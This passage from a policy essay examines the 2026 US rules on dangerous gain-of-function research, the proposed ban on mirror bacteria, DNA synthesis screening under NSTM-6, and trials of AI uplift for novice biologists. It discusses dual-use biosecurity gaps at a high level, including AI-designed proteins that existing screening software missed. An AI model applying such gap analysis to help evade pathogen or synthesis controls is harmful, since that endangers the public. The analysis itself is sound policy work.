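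| Involving countries or entities of concern | It takes place in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad under an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | It could pose a threat and takes place in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after the agency assesses the risk |

The line between the first two categories is unclear, even though it decides whether a project can get money at all. Suppose a team wants to expose a virus to a new drug to see whether resistance develops, and experts put the chance at one in ten. Because the policy gives no number for a "substantial risk", one official could prohibit the study and another could send it for review. A footnote adds to the confusion by calling for any contribution to new medicines to be weighed against the possible harm, which is odd for research that the policy prohibits outright. Lipsitch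 probably had such gaps in mind when he said that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

### Attestations, audits and penalties

A scientist who wants federal money for life sciences research must go through up to four steps:

1. She decides whether the project falls into either gain-of-function category and attests to her answer in writing. Her institution certifies it.
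2. If the project might qualify, she and a review committee at her institution analyze its risks and benefits before she applies.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place.
4. A single independent body, serving all agencies, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The agency then decides.

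The independent body responds to the complaint that funders judged their own projects. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report. But the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and it only gives advice. An agency can also ask for a faster review within 30 days in an emergency or for research critical to national security.

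The system still depends on the scientist's own attestation, because she normally avoids the review if she says her project is harmless. The agency checks her answer, and the independent body may also audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. A false attestation has at most a one in four chance of being audited that year. Someone who submitted three false attestations would have at most a 58% chance of facing at least one audit (1 − 0.75³), if the audits are independent. The policy sets no minimum, so the chance could be much lower.

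A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties can apply even to someone who fails to recognize and report a dangerous result she did not expect. Compliance also becomes a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government, so falsely attesting to compliance could lead to a fraud case.

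Five years without federal grants would close many academic laboratories. Scientists will probably respond by declaring more projects than they need to or by avoiding some subjects. A quarter of the researchers in Kempner's survey avoided some subjects after a political attack, even though none of them lost a grant.

### Private money

The prohibition applies only to federal funding. The White House could impose it without Congress because the government can set conditions on its own grants, but stopping all such research would need a new law. Under the policy, a working group will look into possible laws and regulations for private research.

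Universities that take federal life sciences money must check all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions and report any dangerous privately funded work once a year. The policy encourages but doesn't require them to stop that work. A company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring this advice could count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines had the same gap in 1976.

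A federal program controls who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and it applies to private laboratories regardless of who funds the work. Because the program relies on a list, an experiment that made an unlisted microbe dangerous could escape it at first. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress in 2025, would not have closed this gap for privately funded work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would create a board to review federal funding for high-risk research.

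### Designing a pathogen on a computer

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country or entity of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent. A biologist could therefore use a federal grant to ask an AI model which changes would let a virus evade a vaccine, but not to make a virus with those changes if that virus could do serious harm.

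By definition, the prohibition covers research "with a biological agent", and a genetic sequence in a computer file is not one. The U.S. Government does not explain this limit further, but there are good practical reasons for it. A file cannot infect a laboratory worker, and a model that predicts how a virus will evade immunity can also help design a better vaccine. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* points out that the administration also wants AI to speed up biotechnology, one of the priorities of its Genesis Mission.

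The exemption is harder to reconcile with another part of the policy, which lists information hazards among the serious consequences that make research dangerous. A reliable design for a pandemic virus would be an information hazard whether it came from a laboratory or a model. This conflict mattered less when only an experiment could show whether a design would work. As predictions improve, more of the dangerous knowledge will exist before the veto applies. The policy's only response is a group of officials to monitor developments in AI and biology.

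A funding rule should probably still draw the line at making the agent. Anyone can run a calculation without a grant, while building and testing a virus takes materials, equipment and skill. But someone who wants to cause harm is unlikely to apply for a federal grant, so stopping them depends on other controls, such as those on pathogens and synthetic DNA.

AI could also make some of the disputed experiments unnecessary. If a model could predict which mutations let bird flu spread between mammals, health officials could watch for them without anybody creating the virus. That would remove the risk of an accident, but someone could still misuse the prediction. Scientists would also struggle to check it, because the most direct test is to create the virus.

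### Objections and defenses

The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, supports oversight but objects to the broad definitions, the unclear line between the two categories, and the high penalty. ASM (2026) expects the ban to leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer to invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins who wrote for the virology journal in 2024, told *Science* she thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

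Specialists in infection prevention had similar worries. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued that preventing outbreaks requires safe research on the most threatening pathogens. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. The 2017 panel's record is a fairly good answer to her question. Vangie Dennis, another consultant, supported the policy as a way to reduce risk while research continues.

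Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, has made the main case for the policy. He considers some categories of research too risky to pursue and wants everyone in biomedical research to assess risks and answer for their reports. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Bhattacharya had gone further when Trump signed the order in 2025, denying that such research protects anyone from pandemics. The policy also contains much of what Ebright asked for in September 2025: a clearer definition, monitoring, and loss of funding for institutions that break the rules. Ebright had warned that a ban limited to China and similar countries would be a "tragic error", because an accident in the United States would be just as dangerous.

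The two sides disagree most about how much these experiments help. Defenders of the research cite vaccines and early warning as benefits, but it is hard to show that a particular vaccine depended on making a pathogen more dangerous. The policy allows developing vaccines and other medical products, though part of ASM's concern is the basic research that comes before them.

The risk clearly depends on the pathogen. Stich's method of breaking a disaster into steps was reassuring about recombinant DNA, because a bacterium that escaped the laboratory would still have had to survive and spread. An experiment that helps a deadly flu virus spread through the air removes one of those obstacles, which leaves the laboratory's containment as the main protection. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so the case for halting experiments on it is far weaker. A policy aimed only at viruses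 that could cause a pandemic would keep most of the benefit of a broader halt and answer many of the objections to it.

### What was in force by December 2026

The 2026 policy replaced the federal rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but much of what was needed to carry it out was still missing months later. The independent review body was due by mid-October and the agencies' detailed guidance by November 17. In July, NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research would stay paused until NIH had its own rules. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with NIH notices up to November 16, includes no such rules and still describes the pause as in place.

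By December the funding ban was in force and the pause apparently was too, but scientists with "potential" projects seem to have had no working route to approval, so the separate category made little difference to them. Their moratorium will end only when officials finish writing guidance, whatever the scientists learn about the risks of their own experiments. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

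### Dual-use research in preprints

The 2026 policy does little at the publication step, where the H5N1 dispute began. It suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts. Authors can also post a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, on a public server.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for dual-use content in the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. A search for the names of pathogens, techniques and policy terms picked out 2,361 papers. The AI model GPT-4.1 scored the 1,000 most recent on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might widen the range of species that a pathogen infects. Each score ran from 0 to 5 and was the average of three runs. The model gave 232 papers a score of 3 or more on at least one criterion. If the other 1,361 papers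 were similar, about 1% of all the preprints would reach that level.

This is good evidence that such work routinely appears in the open, but weak evidence that any of it is dangerous. No group of experts checked the scores on a large scale, and the model's three runs agreed well enough for even tentative conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria. An abstract can mention a wider host range without explaining how to produce one, and many of the papers had ordinary public health aims. The method also flagged a 2026 preprint from outside the sample on how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, which is a legitimate public health question. However, Sharma and colleagues did not read the methods sections, where the most useful details usually are.

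They attribute the weak control partly to the servers, which screen submissions quickly, and partly to how easily authors can avoid a stricter journal. They propose letting authors declare dual-use content when they submit a paper, and letting journals publish abstracts openly while restricting detailed methods to verified researchers. AI could help with the screening, as it did in their study, but people would still have to judge the papers it picked out. In 2012, the advisory board took about four months to decide what to do about two papers, and six members still disagreed about one of them.

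## Mirror life: a ban sought before the thing exists

US officials tried to control the bird flu experiments only after scientists had done them. Some of the people who once hoped to create mirror life now want to ban it, probably at least ten years before anyone could succeed. They still have to decide which of the earlier steps to stop, and many of those steps have other uses.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

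A left hand has the same parts as a right hand but doesn't fit a right-hand glove. Many molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, a property chemists call chirality. Life almost always uses just one form. Cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed building blocks, and nobody knows why.

Molecules of the opposite form, called mirror molecules, work normally with one another but often don't fit the molecules of living things. Mirror glucose tastes sweet but has no calories because the body's enzymes cannot process it (Zhu, 2025). Drugs made from mirror molecules can last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response. Companies and laboratories are developing dozens of them.

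These molecules cannot reproduce, but a bacterium made entirely of them could. Somebody would have to make such a bacterium, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an existing cell's chiral molecules at once.

### The case for danger

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. The 38 researchers published the article in *Science* that December, along with a 299-page technical report. Their argument has roughly four steps:

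1. A mirror bacterium could feed itself, because some nutrients have no handedness and many natural bacteria can live on those alone.
2. It could get into the body. Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them.
3. The immune system might not notice it, because many of the receptors that detect bacteria recognize only molecules of the usual handedness. The bacterium could then multiply unchecked, perhaps in a wide range of species.
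4. Its natural enemies might leave it alone. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to consume it. It could spread like an invasive species and keep causing new infections.

Some direct evidence supports the third step. Immune cells must cut up proteins to recognize them, and in experiments they had trouble doing this with mirror proteins, which also did not reliably trigger antibodies. Much of the rest is inference from natural bacteria, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. Adamala and her co-authors call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they cannot rule out the worst case.

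Signers differ in how sure they sound. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate, predicts in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that mirror organisms would escape immune surveillance completely or almost completely. Michael Kay, a biochemist, is more cautious, saying in IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria and Are They a Threat to Humanity* that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate".

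Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but evolution or a person might remove that dependence. New drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

### Why its makers changed their minds

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation and settled on mirror bacteria. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes their excitement. The foundation awarded $4 million for work toward mirror cells, and Kate Adamala, later the first author of the *Science* article, shared the grant. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass recall hoping to study life with less contamination and to make drugs that the body would not break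 down.

Chemists at Purdue University had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but nobody examined the danger thoroughly. John Glass, who attended the 2019 meeting, told Ornes, "There was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". Chemists making mirror molecules and biologists building artificial cells also knew little of each other's progress.

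The doubts came from outside this group. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into the risk with money from Open Philanthropy, a nonprofit that funds work on catastrophic risks. In 2022 he told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, about his worry, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning, and none did. A larger group, including Adamala, then spent months trying to refute the idea that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

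The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala says the properties that had attracted her to mirror cells became "the reasons we're terrified of it now".

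Their reversal is persuasive because some of them gave up work they had wanted to do, as Berg's group did in 1974. But the signers reached their view together, and anyone they failed to convince would not have signed, so the 38 signatures are not independent judgments. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety provided a better check when it examined the analysis separately in 2025. It supported the key findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025).

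### From statements to funding rules

At the 2025 Asilomar meeting, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the authors in an appeal against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still aimed to create it. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The committee can only advise. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had put a moratorium in place.

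WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. WHO referred governments to its existing guidance on dual-use research and did not itself call for a ban.

Unlike Sinsheimer, the Asilomar signers said what would end their veto, though the condition may be impossible to meet in full. Scientists can test how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, but they would have to make a mirror bacterium to see how one behaves. A strong immune response to the molecules would be reassuring, but without one the ban would in practice be permanent.

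Funders have more power than people who sign statements. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other US funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at mirror organisms, and the July 2026 US policy restricts federal money for creating them. Cuéllar and his co-authors warn that researchers could look for another funder, so they want commitments from as many agencies as possible, especially the largest. Researchers quoted in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* think creating mirror microbes would take about half a billion dollars, which makes withholding money a promising way to prevent it.

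The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has convened experts in a *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* to recommend where governments and others should set limits. The four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese state research institute, which should help the recommendations gain support internationally. But the group's stated purpose is to prevent mirror life, so it is not investigating whether the danger is real. It receives administrative support from the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which some of the scientists who warned of the danger helped to found.

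### Which step to stop

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that scientists should be allowed to make small mirror molecules, and hardly anyone wants a mirror bacterium. They disagree about the research in between, especially the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version would assemble mirror proteins.

| Where the limit would go | Who proposes it | What would remain allowed |
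|---|---|---|
| Research that aims to create a mirror organism | Fady, as a first step | Anything done for another purpose |
| A complete mirror genome or set of proteins, as well as research that aims at an organism | Adamala and colleagues | Individual mirror molecules and most work on artificial cells |
| A mirror ribosome | Adamala herself, among others | Mirror molecules made by chemical methods |
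| No special limit on mirror molecules until somebody builds a self-replicating natural cell from its parts | Zhu | All current work on mirror molecules |

A rule about aims is easy to agree on, and it would have stopped the 2019 project. But it would not cover groups that work on ribosomes for other reasons, and someone with bad intentions could state a different aim. A rule about what people make is easier to check and covers progress that nobody intended.

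Such a rule needs a safety margin. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the *Science* article and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, says in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". Even a small step over such a line would create the danger. But an earlier line stops more useful work, and it is less certain that the steps it forbids would ever have led to a mirror organism.

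Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. He expects it to speed up the search for drugs, and says it could produce only short peptides and small proteins. Adamala told Ornes that the path from mirror ribosomes to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward, but Zhu sees a fundamental gap between them. If Adamala is right, a limit at the complete genome leaves little margin of safety. If Zhu is right, a limit at the ribosome would give up medicines for almost no extra safety. Zhu's own project is at stake, but he knows the biology as well as anyone and could still be right.

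Fady would accept mirror ribosomes if nobody ever put one into a living organism or an artificial cell. This compromise would keep most of the medical benefit, but everyone who later learned the method would have to respect that condition.

Zhu proposes treating the first natural cell built from biological parts as a checkpoint. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he thinks governments would still have time to act and would know more by then. He may be right about the science but too hopeful that governments would act in time. Oehm fears that if people wait too long to discuss limits, scientists will already have done the research.

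Controls on materials could support any of these limits. BBC Science Focus describes a proposal that would let DNA suppliers sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but nothing resembling a large part of a genome. Adamala and colleagues also suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. Others would ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Doubts about the danger and the alarm

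David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence for immune evasion is weak. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror peptides have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. Other critics point to glycans, carbohydrates that occur naturally in both mirror-image forms, and note that the immune system can recognize either form. A mirror bacterium covered in glycans might be more visible to the immune system than an isolated mirror protein.

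WHO agrees with Perrin that some antibiotics should work, but it identifies only a few and notes that mirror bacteria might develop resistance. Even good antibiotics would do little for forests or wild animals. The objection about immunity is more important because it applies to every species whose immune system can detect glycans. Researchers can also test part of it without making anything dangerous, and Fady's organization is offering grants for such experiments.

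Other scientists doubt that anyone can assess the risk. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or competitive outside a laboratory. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, expects mirror organisms to compete badly. He told Scientific American that acting now was like "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road".

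Zhu makes a similar point with alternating current and adds that if distant dangers justified moratoria, scientists would need them in many other fields. It is fair to ask for a general principle, and one that fits this case is to forgo a technology if it might do irreversible harm worldwide and its benefits are available in other ways. This principle would have allowed the transistor and alternating current because nothing else could have replaced them. It also makes uncertainty a weaker argument against banning mirror bacteria than against banning mirror ribosomes, which may be valuable. So little would be lost by giving up mirror bacteria that even a small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a ban.

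In Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science about the dangers of synthesizing* (2024), the Spanish biotechnologist Víctor de Lorenzo worries that the alarm reflects a "firefighter-pyromaniac paradox", in which scientists create a problem, warn about it and then offer to lead the solution, which draws attention to their field. He also objects that almost all the warning's authors were from the United States or its orbit. That seems overstated, since they worked in nine countries, including China, India and Brazil.

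A more serious worry is that the alarm might attract somebody who wants to do harm. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, and a long public report on feasibility is a good example. But secrecy was hardly possible, because the idea had been in print since 1992 and governments were paying for the research. Without the warning, well-meaning scientists would have kept working toward mirror cells, unaware of the danger. Since nobody can yet make the organism, the warning probably did more good than harm, but detailed accounts of how to make one will become more hazardous as the technology improves.

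### Low demand and faster research

Oehm considers this debate easier than most because mirror bacteria are dangerous without being very useful, and most of the benefit would come from mirror molecules, which are not very dangerous. Cuéllar and his co-authors contrast mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed when governments tried to control them and gave their owners a strategic advantage.

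Until recently, funders in several countries supported work toward mirror cells, and it took a long campaign to change their minds. Demand for the work could return. Glass said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life safely and keep it contained. The veto has held so far, but nobody has yet been able to build mirror life.

In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), from the US research organization RAND, put the creation of mirror life 10 to 30 years away. The *Science* article gave the same range in 2025, but the two estimates are not independent, because Matthew Nicotra co-wrote the article and also worked on RAND's guide. Cuéllar and his co-authors thought a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might be faster, but they did not say by how much.

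Adamala and colleagues want anyone who tries to make mirror bacteria to face several steps that are scientifically challenging, expensive and slow. AI mostly reduces the scientific difficulty. It can connect findings from separate fields, which the scientists at the 2019 meeting had failed to do, and the US policy exempts such research because it is purely computational. The laboratory work is harder to speed up. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a cell needs hundreds to thousands of components, many of which nobody has yet characterized. Automated laboratories could shorten this work too, so governments should not count on having ten years.

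AI could also reduce the benefits lost to a strict limit. If it helped chemists make mirror drugs more cheaply without a mirror ribosome, there would be less reason to build one.

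## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist can order ordinary DNA online and often have it within days, though nobody can order a mirror genome. The July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens does not cover a design until somebody plans to make the organism. At that point, the designer will often need DNA from a supplier. Synthesis screening means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, before the supplier makes the material. It is perhaps the best test of whether governments can still enforce a veto on experiments when AI has made the thinking easy.

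### How screening works

The customer sends the supplier a file with a sequence of letters, each standing for a nucleotide, one of the building blocks of DNA. The supplier's machines link nucleotides in that order into short strands and join these into longer ones. The supplier then ships the DNA. Most customers want it for routine work, such as testing for a disease or improving an enzyme.

In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening to that experiment. In the mid-2000s, private organizations developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

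The procedure has changed little in outline. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) sets out what the US government expected of suppliers under its 2024 framework, which included roughly these steps:

1. Software compares the order with known "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. If it finds a match, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material.
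3. If the order still looks illegitimate, the supplier reports it to the authorities.
4. The supplier keeps a record, which could help investigators trace the material later.

Customers may also pass the material on after delivery. US health department guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, therefore recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer.

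A match is often innocent, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones and vaccine developers need pieces of dangerous viruses. A customer with a good reason can still get the DNA. Screening is a much narrower veto than a moratorium because it keeps certain material from certain people and leaves everyone else free to pursue the question.

### The US policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), 15 months after the deadline in Executive Order 14292. The same order also led to the July policy. The fullest account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that wants mandatory screening for the whole market.

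Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to use "Adherent Suppliers" when buying synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA or benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. To qualify, a supplier must have a verified screener check the sequence of every order of 50 or more nucleotides. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies the screeners, and the health and agriculture departments maintain a public list of suppliers.

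The 2024 framework relied mostly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Rutgers' summary for its researchers gives the framework's length limits and record-keeping rule.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest order to screen | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own public statement | A screener that NIST has verified, and a place on the government's list |
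| How long suppliers keep records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Who reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized |

NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get orders past their screening. This is a clear improvement, because a supplier could previously attest to good screening without anyone checking how well it worked.

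The rule on benchtop machines may matter more in the long run, because a laboratory with its own synthesizer does not need to order DNA. A rule that applied only to orders would weaken as the machines spread. NSTM-6 builds the check into the machine and allows limited offline use only under conditions that NIST has verified.

The penalties resemble those of the July policy, including up to five years without federal funding. NTI points out that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control what researchers buy. A central purchasing office can control purchases more easily than it can judge whether an experiment is dangerous, so this policy is probably easier to follow than the July one.

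The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027, so the veto was mostly not yet in force in December 2026. The timetable depends on NIST, whose duties are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work in so little time. The July policy's guidance was already late by then, so this schedule may well be delayed too.

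### Private buyers, other countries and older machines

NSTM-6 does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. It calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI notes that the policy contains no means of enforcing this. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who raised the alarm about mirror life, hopes that suppliers will apply the same checks to all their customers, which may be simpler for those that serve both publicly and privately funded customers. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that do.

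The policy also has no force abroad. Britain has its own guidance, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, but it is not legally binding. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also discusses efforts in the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. This is plausible because the market for synthetic DNA is international, but a supplier that doesn't need American customers wouldn't have this reason to comply.

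The rule on benchtop machines also does not cover machines that laboratories already own. According to 王, the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins criticized this omission and added that biologists can change DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. She regards screening as one tool among many and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

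How much these gaps matter depends on what people expect screening to do. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity projects. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those did it well, a dangerous order sent to a company chosen at random would face an effective check 72% of the time. That would be a poor safeguard if one failure were enough for a catastrophe, but it would deter many people, because a failed attempt could lead to a visit from the FBI. Monrad and colleagues also want access to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers, which limits how strict the checks can be.

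Screening software also has to detect AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that existing software had missed some of these, and they had already worked with its makers on updates that caught most of them. Another approach is for AI tools to mark the proteins they design. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a prototype from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-generated proteins without making them work less well. A watermark could help a supplier recognize a design from a cooperating developer's tool, but the lack of one would not show that a sequence was safe.

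### The June letter and the two bills

Only Congress can require every US supplier to screen orders. On June 3, 2026, an open letter asked Congress to make both screening and recordkeeping mandatory. Its signers included the heads of AI companies, as well as life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026).

The AI companies had an interest in the outcome, since they would pay little of the cost and screening by DNA suppliers would reduce the harm if their own models' refusals failed. But by supporting screening, they also admit that they do not expect refusals alone to be enough. The suppliers who would pay for screening have largely come to the same view. According to NTI, major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole US market. They also have a commercial reason, since a law would bind competitors who now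 save money by not screening. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, the risk that an industry will shape the rules in its own favor.

Two bipartisan bills would set such rules: S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House of Representatives. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into one law that would:

- cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, whether or not the buyer has federal money
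- give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules, and require a review every two years
- authorize NIST to test screeners, including with AI-designed sequences

The bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce them. NTI seems to expect them to lapse, because it suggests passing the combined law early in the next Congress. A law would last longer than NSTM-6, which a future president could withdraw. The recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s all failed, but most of the industry that screening would regulate supports it.

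### Can AI teach a novice to work in a laboratory?

Someone who gets past the screening still has to do the experiment. Laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If AI cannot replace this skill, the gaps in screening matter less.

The main evidence comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks. These ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and together they resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers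 told participants what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety and in using AI.

The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group had ordinary internet access, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
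|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Finished the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So AI did not measurably help people finish the core tasks. It may have helped them get further, since the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. A later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

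Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. As the trial went on, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on users' impressions of what AI does for them.

The result is often cited as reassuring, and it partly is, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a large effect. It is less reassuring that nine of the 153 novices finished the core tasks within eight weeks without a teacher, five of them without AI. They worked in a laboratory stocked with suitable materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain. The trial therefore tested whether novices lack skill. It did not test whether they can get the materials, which is the only obstacle that screening addresses.

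AI helped much more on tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast supports the idea that AI makes the theory easier well before the experiment.

This gap may be narrowing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' conversations with the models in the 2025 trial. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, including about which materials to use, so participants may have failed partly because of the advice and not only because they lacked practical skill. Models from 2026 gave better advice in the same analysis. Nobody followed this advice in a laboratory, so the analysis does not show that novices would now succeed, but it makes the 2025 result a weak guide to current models.

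Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak safeguard in any case because some misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but experts can easily forget how hard the basics once were, and about 94% of the novices in the trial did not finish the core tasks.

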